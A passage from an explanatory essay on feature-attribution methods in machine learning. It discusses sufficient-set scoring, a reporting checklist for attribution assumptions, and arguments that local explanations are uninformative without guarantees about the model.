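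A new v can help if it sets v(S) to 1 when fixing S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then scores 0 and the other three score ⅓ each. But such guarantees are hard to compute. According to Marques-Silva's slides, finding even one minimal sufficient set was impractical for neural networks as of 2022. For a photograph, the guarantee would also have to hold for every possible setting of the other pixels, including adversarial ones, so a sufficient set might have to cover most of the picture.

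### Does stating the assumptions settle it?

Sarpong and Commey defend attributions as long as people state what they mean. They argue that every method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. Their July 2026 survey includes a ten-item reporting checklist based on five choices that define an attribution: how to score a set of visible features, which reference to use, which path to follow, how to alter the input, and what quantity a backward pass should conserve.

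This defence handles disagreement between methods well. Once a report states the neighbourhood each method uses, the gradient's 0 and Integrated Gradients' 1 for the saturated function are both correct descriptions of the same model. The defence also answers much of Marques-Silva and Huang's objection, because a reader who knows that 0.17 is a change in an average has no reason to mistake it for the cause of the prediction.

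Reporting the method, baseline, path and score doesn't solve the problem Bilodeau and colleagues raised. The first three models in the table would produce identical reports, and the user still couldn't tell whether raising x would help. The user also needs information about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument: local explanations of a complex model reveal nothing about its decision function without a guarantee that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. On that basis, it questions whether current methods could satisfy the EU's AI Act.

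An assumption about the model can make the same score informative. If the user knows that the output never falls as x rises, a score of 1 rules out the second model in the table but not the first or third. The user could check that assumption by running the model at several values of x, but for a single feature those runs would answer the original question without any attribution. With thousands of features, nobody can test them all, and an attribution may still help choose which ones to test first, though the theorem does not guarantee that the top-ranked features are the right ones.
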